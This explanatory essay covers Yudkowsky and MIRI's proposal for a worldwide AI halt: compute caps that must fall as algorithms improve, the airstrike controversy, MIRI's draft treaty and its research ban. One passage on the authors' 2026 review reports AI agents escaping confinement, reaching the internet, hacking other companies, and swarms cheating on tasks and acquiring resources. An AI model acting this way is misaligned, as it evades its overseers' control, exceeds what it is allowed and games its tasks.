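# Yudkowsky and MIRI's proposal for a worldwide halt on AI development with limits that tighten as algorithms improve

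## Why a fixed limit on computing power weakens over time

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has worked on the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose president is Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of more capable general AI everywhere at once. They fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect ASI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls human extinction "the expected outcome".

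The halt depends on limiting the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Since 2023, Yudkowsky has wanted that limit to fall as algorithms improve.

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. For language models, a common estimate of the total is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer knows N and D before the run starts, and a regulator could ask for them.

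Capability is much harder to know in advance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, such as its error in predicting the next word, from its capabilities, meaning the problems it can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly with more computation, while capabilities may appear abruptly. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. The draft limits computation because inspectors could check it. AI chips are expensive and specialized, and a frontier run needs thousands of them. The initial compute cap, a legal ceiling on the computation a training run may use, is 10^24 FLOP.

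The cap limits computing power as a stand-in for capability, but the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls as methods and data improve. This is called a rise in algorithmic efficiency. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Cheaper chips account for some of that fall and better algorithms for the rest.

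Let C be the cap in FLOP on the day it takes effect, t the number of years since then, and g the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. A model that needed C at the start needs only C/g^t after t years. To hold capability constant, the cap must therefore fall to

C / g^t.

Suppose the initial cap C is 10^24 FLOP and algorithms become g = 3 times as efficient each year. After three years, the cap must fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to remain as strict. If it stays at 10^24, a developer can legally train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap took effect, nearly seven times the figure that Scher and colleagues give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. If g changes from year to year, the total gain over t years is the product of the yearly factors rather than g^t.

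### How large is g?

The best-known estimate, now dated, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It used results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard bodies of English text, each of which tests how well a model predicts the next word. The paper fitted a scaling law, a formula that gives the prediction error from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), but allowed each parameter or token to count for more every year. The yearly growth that best fitted the data, which is the gain in efficiency, meant that the required computation halved about every eight months, so g is roughly 3. The 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or a g between 1.8 and 5.3.

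They also estimated that the transformer, the 2017 network design that most language models have used since, contributed a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Anson Ho, the first author, has since become one of the estimate's harsher critics. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that his model wrongly assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any one time, and he accepts that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the interval for g runs from 1.5 to 64. The 2024 work also leaves out post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Much of the recent progress comes from post-training, above all from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens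 whatever succeeded. With post-training included, Ho's best guess is now about 10 times a year, and he puts an 80 percent chance on the figure being between 2 and 50.

MIRI's researchers have estimated faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly drop in the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score. One way of averaging the results gives a 60-fold drop per year, and the median is 16-fold. The post's final estimate for the coming year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Such measurements often depend on a handful of models, and Ho notes that the method has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold per year.

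"Catch-up" in that title refers to the computation needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Followers can reduce it through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent as much training computation. Distillation lets developers with little computing power reach old capabilities, but it does little to push the frontier forward, because the larger model has to exist first.

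Experiments have so far given lower estimates of algorithmic progress than historical records have. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements cut computation by less than a factor of two. The large savings came from changes whose value grows with the size of the run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the improvements together raise efficiency by a factor of 2.1 a year. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of that gain (on a logarithmic scale).

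In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Better data contributed a factor of 12.0 over the period and better models a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's starting cap, and the two expect that many gains do not show up at that size.

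| Estimate | What it measures | g per year | A cap of 10^24 FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, very small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated from small runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, published models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10 | 10^21 |
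| MIRI | Catching up with existing benchmark scores | 20 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 2,000 after three years. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but the rows also measure different things, and the work on scale suggests that a single g may not exist. Gundlach and colleagues replace g with a function f(C), the saving a new method brings to a run of size C. To cancel out the new method, a regulator would lower the cap to C/f(C), and f at 10^24 may be far larger than f at 10^18.

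A cap is more effective if much of the measured progress came from running a few good designs at ever larger scale, because stopping the growth in scale then stops that part of the progress too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise infers that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without more FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues add that methods whose benefits appear only in large runs are hard to discover without such runs, and they name regulation among the limits that could slow progress substantially.

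This evidence carries some weight, but the LSTM comparison extrapolates from small experiments across roughly five orders of magnitude, and the study did not test better data or reinforcement learning. Ho observes that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, and he thinks better data explains that more easily than scale does. A g of several times a year under a fixed cap remains plausible, but the evidence is too weak for anyone to responsibly write a schedule of cuts ten years ahead.

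### Why pretraining loss is a different quantity

A regulator might prefer to track progress directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training on text, and loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen.

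*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

METR's chart plots loss against release date, so it cannot show whether g has risen sevenfold. Better algorithms shift the curve of loss against computation to the left, and g is the size of that shift in a year. But loss also falls when a developer keeps the old algorithms and uses more computation, and the chart cannot separate the two effects. One commentator, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the bend appeared because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of stored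 research and spare computing power at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true.

Loss also doesn't measure changes made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training. He adds that companies are hard to compare because different ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores.

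Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that companies held back on pretraining would get more out of reinforcement learning instead and use the delay to find better ways to train. A cap on all training FLOP also limits reinforcement learning, but companies could still improve their training methods, and that progress may be speeding up. Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI itself contributing. In that case, every historical estimate of g is too low for the years when a halt would be in force.

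### The catch-up objection

The catch-up objection is that while developers who obey the cap are delayed at the frontier, more of the other actors reach it, which makes later coordination harder.

The standard model comes from Pilz and colleagues. They write p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on computation, p is the performance of the resulting AI model, and f improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. When f improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, including for the richest developer (the performance effect).

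They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, all of whom want some capability X. As efficiency rises, the large investor gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large investor is far beyond X, so capabilities spread but the leader stays ahead. In practice the lead may even grow, because the biggest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best methods to themselves. Gundlach and colleagues add that methods that work best at large scale favor the developers with the most computing power.

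A halt removes only one of the two effects. Developers who comply stop improving, but the cost of reaching their level keeps falling for anyone who continues the work. Pilz and colleagues write that when performance reaches a natural ceiling and further gains hardly matter, as in reading handwritten digits, smaller actors catch up and the leader slowly loses its advantage. A legal ceiling would do the same for as long as efficiency kept rising somewhere.

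GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. If g is 3 and the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, as it has for AI chips, training a model to the same performance would cost about $73,000 five years later. With the lower g of 2.1, it would cost about $430,000. A small company could afford either amount.

One can make this objection and still accept everything MIRI believes about the danger of ASI. At the start of a halt, a few companies in two countries lead the field, so an agreement needs few signatures and inspectors have a limited number of very large sites to watch. Each year, the field grows to include firms and governments that were far behind when the talks began, and they need fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Lowering the cap keeps legal runs weak, but it also extends the law to ever smaller runs. If g is 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall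 to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, and far more people can afford a run of that size. The developers who respect the halt are likely to be the careful ones, and they lose a lead they might have used for safety research or for defenses against weaker models. If the halt then collapses, the world faces the same danger as before, with more competitors and less time to deal with them.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Pilz and colleagues similarly think a pause by leading developers probably works only while few actors have the capability in question. They say a long pause may need global coordination and strict oversight of computing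 resources, and warn that even then full control "may remain an elusive goal".

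## What Yudkowsky asked for in 2023 and in the 2025 book

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought the signatories were asking for far too little, as he explained in TIME magazine on March 29.

Yudkowsky argued that six months was too short partly by comparing safety work with earlier AI research. Researchers took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill literally everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. That would be 30 years or more, but the comparison is loose because the length of one research effort doesn't determine the length of the other. His better argument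 was that people in most fields learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failed first attempt at superhuman AI to learn from it. Researchers would need the solution before that attempt, and if the problem is anywhere near as hard as he believes, six months is plainly too short.

He asked governments for the following:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries;
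- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train most AI);
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, which would move "downward over the coming years" to offset more efficient algorithms;
- tracking of every GPU sold;
- willingness to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike if a country outside the agreement builds one.

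He considered a single exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters. He also said that if the United States went first, it would have to convince China that it was not seeking an advantage.

Yudkowsky's article devotes one sentence to the falling ceiling and gives no starting figure or rate of decrease. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from a factor of 1.57 to a factor of 20, so a regulator would not know whether to cut the ceiling by about a third in the first year or by 95 percent. Yudkowsky also named no institution to set the ceiling, inspect the clusters or decide when a data center had gone rogue. This is a troubling gap because his proposal includes airstrikes on rogue data centers. He did not ask for a ban on research, so scientists could have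 kept publishing better training methods while regulators lowered the ceiling to compensate.

Yudkowsky changed course when he asked governments for help. In 2021 he had argued that AI risk was a technical problem, given how much coordination was plausible. He later told a reader that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but "There is just nothing else left." MIRI made a similar change, and in January 2024 its new chief executive announced that policy work offered a little hope.

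### The dispute over airstrikes

Much of the reaction concerned two sentences. In one, Yudkowsky asked governments to fear a shooting conflict less than a violation of the moratorium. In the other, he wanted allied nuclear countries to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* took this to mean that governments should "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research. It also argued that if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other country, it would mean war, "full stop", and that Yudkowsky was prepared to risk billions of lives to prevent something hypothetical.

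Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that a data center that might kill everyone on Earth should be attacked with conventional weapons, even if the country building it threatened nuclear retaliation. The "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that the country would carry out that threat. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The article's wording supports him on this point, and Vice's writer misread it.

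The clarification does not make the proposal milder. Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it is extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it will bomb a non-signatory. He offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. Others in the debate added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria. But neither Iraq nor Syria could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so neither strike is much of a precedent for the case that alarmed people, an attack on a country that could.

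Yudkowsky wanted countries to announce this threat in advance. He argued that both world wars began because countries had been unclear about what would make them fight. If the United States, Britain and China come to believe that a large GPU cluster in Russia could kill their entire populations, they will attack it whatever Russia threatens, and everyone is safer if Russia knows this before it starts building. He noted that this holds even if the belief about AI is false. The threat also means that the plan can work without every country's signature, which he thought impossible to get.

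One critic answered by imagining the reverse case, in which China gives the United States an ultimatum. Americans who don't share the fear would not comply, and would probably move their data centers to places that bombs can't reach. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or bomb Silicon Valley. The ultimatum would have raised the risk of nuclear war without lowering the risk from AI. The critic knew that Yudkowsky wanted a treaty among many countries, with strikes as a last resort, but thought a nuclear-armed country that refused to join would still force the others to choose between backing down and bombing. The objection is strong if the holdout thinks the danger is imaginary and the cluster vital, but weaker if most great powers have joined, because the holdout then has more to lose and better reason to believe the threat.

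People also argued over whether the article was a "call for violence". Its defenders said that by this standard every law enforced by police is a call for violence. Others replied that bombing a country for breaking an agreement it never signed is preemptive war, and that police work is a poor comparison. Yudkowsky was still arguing about this in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which begins from P. J. O'Rourke's remark that governments collect all taxes at gunpoint. He accepts that force backs the law but thinks the form that violence takes makes an important difference, even if some of his fellow libertarians see no deep moral distinction.

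Much of this disagreement depends on how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. One opponent, who put the chance below 20 percent, called the plan insane but granted that it made sense for someone who put the chance above 99 percent. Another reader pointed out that even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion. That is a good argument for decades of safety research but a much weaker one for airstrikes on a nuclear power, since a nuclear war could kill far more than 80 million people.

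### Eight GPUs and a ban on research

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025. Most of the book argues that ASI would be fatal, and a late chapter covers policy. That chapter adds a numerical limit and a ban on research, both of which the TIME article lacked.

The 2025 book proposes international monitoring for anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, so eight cost about $240,000, which many small companies and university departments could afford. Nobody could train a frontier model on so few. Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, chose a low threshold because, as they write in the book's online supplement, "We don't know where the critical thresholds are."

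A low limit also stays effective for longer as algorithms improve. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a longer essay in the supplement, says governments could probably find every relevant data center as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only eight in a little under nine years, with the same length and result. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would take about four years. The eight-chip limit therefore leaves a margin, but a much smaller one than the gap between eight and 100,000 suggests.

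Readers of the book have argued over whether the figure amounts to a ban on having more than eight GPUs. One defender called that reading a straw man, though one he expected to be common, and said eight GPUs is a possible level at which monitoring starts and the world begins to care whether the owner is bringing superintelligence closer. The correction is fair, since a hospital or a weather service could keep a large cluster if it let inspectors in. However, the supplement's answer to the complaint that the authors want to control how many advanced AI chips individuals can own begins with "Yes." Monitoring existing chips requires physical access to them, so someone with nine GPUs at home may find a monitoring threshold hard to tell from a ban.

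The exchange also addressed which chips the limit would cover. The authors had written that AI chips are tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, so tracking them would barely affect consumers. A critic objected that this compared data-center chips with ordinary processors, when the limit would first affect the graphics cards that people buy for games. One of the authors largely agreed, saying that the gap between an H100 and the best consumer cards is probably less than tenfold and that some desktop cards sold for AI come within a factor of three, so a treaty would probably control those too. The author thought that banning top-end graphics cards would be "not so bad", but that a treaty that had to ban laptops would be very costly or impossible.

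The ban on research addresses the gap in the TIME article. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to outlaw work on more efficient AI methods because further breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building ASI. The ban is supposed to slow progress itself, while lowering the ceiling on computing power offsets progress after it has happened. When Jon Bateman interviewed Soares for a Carnegie Endowment podcast in late 2025, he summed up the whole proposal as a binding freeze on most advanced AI research.

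Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve frontier algorithms, though they say a cautious count would be much higher, given the world's tens of millions of software engineers. They expect that nearly all researchers would obey a ban with real penalties. Governments could require a license to publish or export certain results. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists voluntarily refrained from certain experiments with recombinant DNA, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI researchers would show similar restraint without a law, given the money involved.

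They accept that some people would carry on in secret, but argue that these people would make slower progress without funding or respectable collaborators. That seems right, but the argument also depends on algorithmic progress needing rare human skill. They warn that control could become especially difficult once AI systems automate parts of the research. Such systems are easy to copy and need far less hardware to run than to train, and a law that works by deterring or paying a few thousand people would have no effect on the copies.

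Chips are easier to control. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and they depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop production of new AI chips and expect that a country would need more than a decade to rebuild the supply chain. Existing chips could go on running models such as ChatGPT under inspection. Hiding a large number of them would be difficult because of the electricity they use. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a data center inside a mountain, powered by diesel generators so that transmission lines don't reveal it. By their rough calculation, 10,000 chips would need about one tanker truck of fuel a day and 200,000 would need 20, though a few dozen would not need a tanker.

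Some people who fear ASI would rather put all frontier work into one internationally controlled project and ban the rest. MIRI (2025) rejected this in the month the book appeared, arguing that "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." An international team would still not know how to make ASI safe. The proposed halt therefore has no legal route to ASI and needs some other way to end.

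The supplement also contains *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The authors say they are not versed in international law and offer the draft only as an illustration. They think a treaty would hold if leaders understood that their own families would die, but *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* adds that the treaty would still need monitoring and enforcement.

### How the halt is supposed to end

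In 2023 Yudkowsky called the moratorium indefinite. The supplement aims to prevent ASI "for decades", but it answers "No" to the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* Researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or some rogue actor would get around the ban. Humanity will then either go extinct or somehow manage the transition to a world with smarter beings in it. The halt is meant to improve the odds of a successful transition.

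Yudkowsky and Soares propose biotechnology as the way out. If people can hold off ASI for several decades, biologists may learn to make humans more intelligent, and smarter humans might solve the alignment problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The plan follows from Yudkowsky's view that the first attempt has to succeed, which means researchers must get the theory right beforehand because they cannot learn by trial and error. He and Soares think today's researchers are nowhere near that, so giving the same people more time might not be enough. The exemption for biology that Yudkowsky considered in 2023 would have suited this plan, but a ban on nearly all AI research would also take away some of the biologists' tools.

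A serious objection is that making people smarter, the proposed way out of the halt, may take longer than the halt can last. If the method works only on embryos, the children will need time to grow up and learn the field, perhaps 25 years after the method is ready. Suppose the research ban holds algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, below even the lowest historical estimate of 1.57. Over 25 years, the computation needed for a given capability would still fall by a factor of about 700. A training run that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 1.4 × 10^21, which a single H100 sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second could finish in about six weeks. Progress might reach a natural limit first, but nobody knows where that limit is. A method that made adults smarter would shorten the wait considerably, but no one has one yet.

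Even readers who favor a halt disagree about its length. One of them thinks the world might need decades but isn't certain to, since alignment could be easier than MIRI thinks. Another worry is that AI development could restart with a sudden jump after a 30-year halt, when a gradual rise would be safer. A supporter of the treaty replied that whoever can end the halt on purpose can also choose to end it slowly, which is true but doesn't help if the halt ends because somebody broke it.

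### The authors' review in September 2026

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) reviewed the year since its publication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. The book had found an unusual range of admirers, from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, and Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January. AI had changed more than the politics had. By March, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. In May, AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their confines and reaching the internet, and in July they hacked other companies. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

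These events also matter for enforcement. Under the plan in the book's supplement, inspectors would check what a data center's owner is using it for. They would now also have to catch anything agents do there without the owner's knowledge.

In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), published the day before the anniversary, Soares wrote that a weaker form of his view, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. He asked why the companies don't stop if they are so worried. Tang reports in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that more than 1,000 people at frontier laboratories had already signed a letter in late July calling on the US government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself. That is much less than a halt, but any treaty would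 also need the US government to take part.

People who share Yudkowsky's fear disagree about how much to rely on a treaty. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thinks people were right to put more effort into a global pause after 2023, and he still thinks it offers the best chance of survival. But he thinks some of them now neglect the fallback plan, in which the more careful companies stop together for as long as their lead lasts and spend that time on safety research.

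Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He suggests MIRI's draft agreement as one of two models for the talks.

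## How MIRI's draft agreement sets and lowers the limits

MIRI's technical governance team published two papers that laid the groundwork for its draft agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how the United States and China could check each other's AI chips, training runs and model tests. They thought most of the technical methods needed years of development, but that inspectors with physical access to data centers could often do the same job. They also expected the inspectors' work to grow, because smaller sites would need watching as training became more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 takes only about 1,000 in 2024. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They favored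 building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology for stopping dangerous AI work everywhere, and then halting. Governments could build the switch before they agreed to use it.

### The starting limits

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft agreement of November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its rules on training depend on the size of the run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
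- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first open its code and data to inspectors. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the training site, must then approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The draft has a rule on older models because by mid-2025 developers had already used more than 10^24 FLOP on each of 50 to 100 models, and anyone can download many of these. Governments can't recall them, but they can try to stop people from improving them much. The draft also allows exceptions, some above the cap, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

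A separate limit applies to hardware. Within 120 days, each country must declare every covered chip cluster, a linked set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, but they accept that it may have to fall to eight, the figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

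The hardware limit supports the compute cap. An H100 running at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, someone with 16 undeclared chips could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### Who can lower the limits

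The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, which runs the inspections under a Director-General, and an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. It sets no schedule for lowering the limits. If waiting would endanger security, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either country can veto it.

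The need for consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to loosen it, as Scher and colleagues say, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten, and a fixed compute cap weakens as algorithms improve. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A kiloton is as destructive now as it was in 1974, whereas 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model every year. If efficiency triples annually and the two countries spend a year arguing about a cut, the cap has in effect tripled, so the country that opposes the cut gets a looser limit just by not agreeing. The draft also requires a review conference every three years, but at that rate efficiency would rise 27-fold between conferences.

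The online treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same starting limits and also lacks a schedule, but it gives the decision to a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and member countries elect the other ten. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could lower or raise the cap, even if the United States and China both objected. This council could respond faster than the two-member council and is less likely to deadlock, but it is less realistic because it seems unlikely that either country would let others outvote it on a matter it considers vital.

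Under both texts, officials would test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to revise those limits. That seems wiser than lowering them on a timetable, since estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ widely. The drawback is that each cut needs a new political decision.

### How far the limits would have to fall

If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a limit that starts at L must fall to a lower value M after ln(L/M) / ln g years. For the draft's limits this gives:

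| Reduction needed to stay as strict | Years if g = 3 | Years if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap, from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Cluster limit, from 16 H100s to one | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Cluster limit, from 16 H100s to a home computer | 3.5–4.6 | 1.7–2.2 |

The bottom row relies on MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, which puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

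The limits have to fall together. If governments cut the cap to 10^22 FLOP but still let people keep 16 undeclared chips, the owner of those chips could reach the cap in about a week, compared with two years before the cut. Over the same period, the approval threshold would also have to fall from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in 28 hours. A graduate student training a small model would then need an American and a Chinese inspector present.

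A falling cap would therefore eventually lead to the monitoring of home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. They want to ban research to slow efficiency gains and keep the limits high enough for governments to enforce.

### What the research ban covers

Their case for a ban rests on the risk of sudden advances as well as on steady progress. A single discovery on the scale of the transformer could bring a large jump with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI other than deep learning that needs far less computation, and chip limits would then do little.

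Restricted research covers much better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. The technical body sorts restricted research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and banned work, which no country may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't make AI more capable in general.

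The book's treaty defines restricted research more broadly than the November draft does. It covers any improvement in frontier methods that would make models more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft restricts only training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. This allows more research, but it may miss the steady progress that the ban is meant to stop. For example, ten improvements of 12 percent each would together triple efficiency, though none is dramatic alone. The technical body could widen the draft's definition, subject to the council's veto.

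The draft also includes a list of approved techniques. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only these techniques, and inspectors check the code before each run begins. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. The technical body can also test the finished models. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP scored higher each year while the list stayed the same, officials would know that they had missed some progress and that the limits should fall. But these checks reveal only progress used in declared runs, and a group that had secretly found a much better method would have a strong reason not to declare a run that used it.

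### Objections to the caps and the ban

A cap may encourage research into efficiency, because developers who can't use more computation have to look for better algorithms. Barnett and Scher raised this possibility in 2025 as one of about 400 open research questions. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) partly answers it. He expects criminal penalties and social stigma to drive away investors and most researchers, cutting total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would become a gain of 12 percent at most, and at that rate the cap would take about 42 years to fall to 10^22 FLOP. Progress would probably slow less than that, since many researchers now duplicate one another's work and those who broke the law would be unusually determined. Even so,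 the ban would more than offset the incentive the cap creates, as long as people do the research.

Verifying the ban is much harder than verifying the cap. Scher cites a 2025 study in which his colleague Peter Barnett examined the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Both figures are below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But he notes that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the state of the art need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

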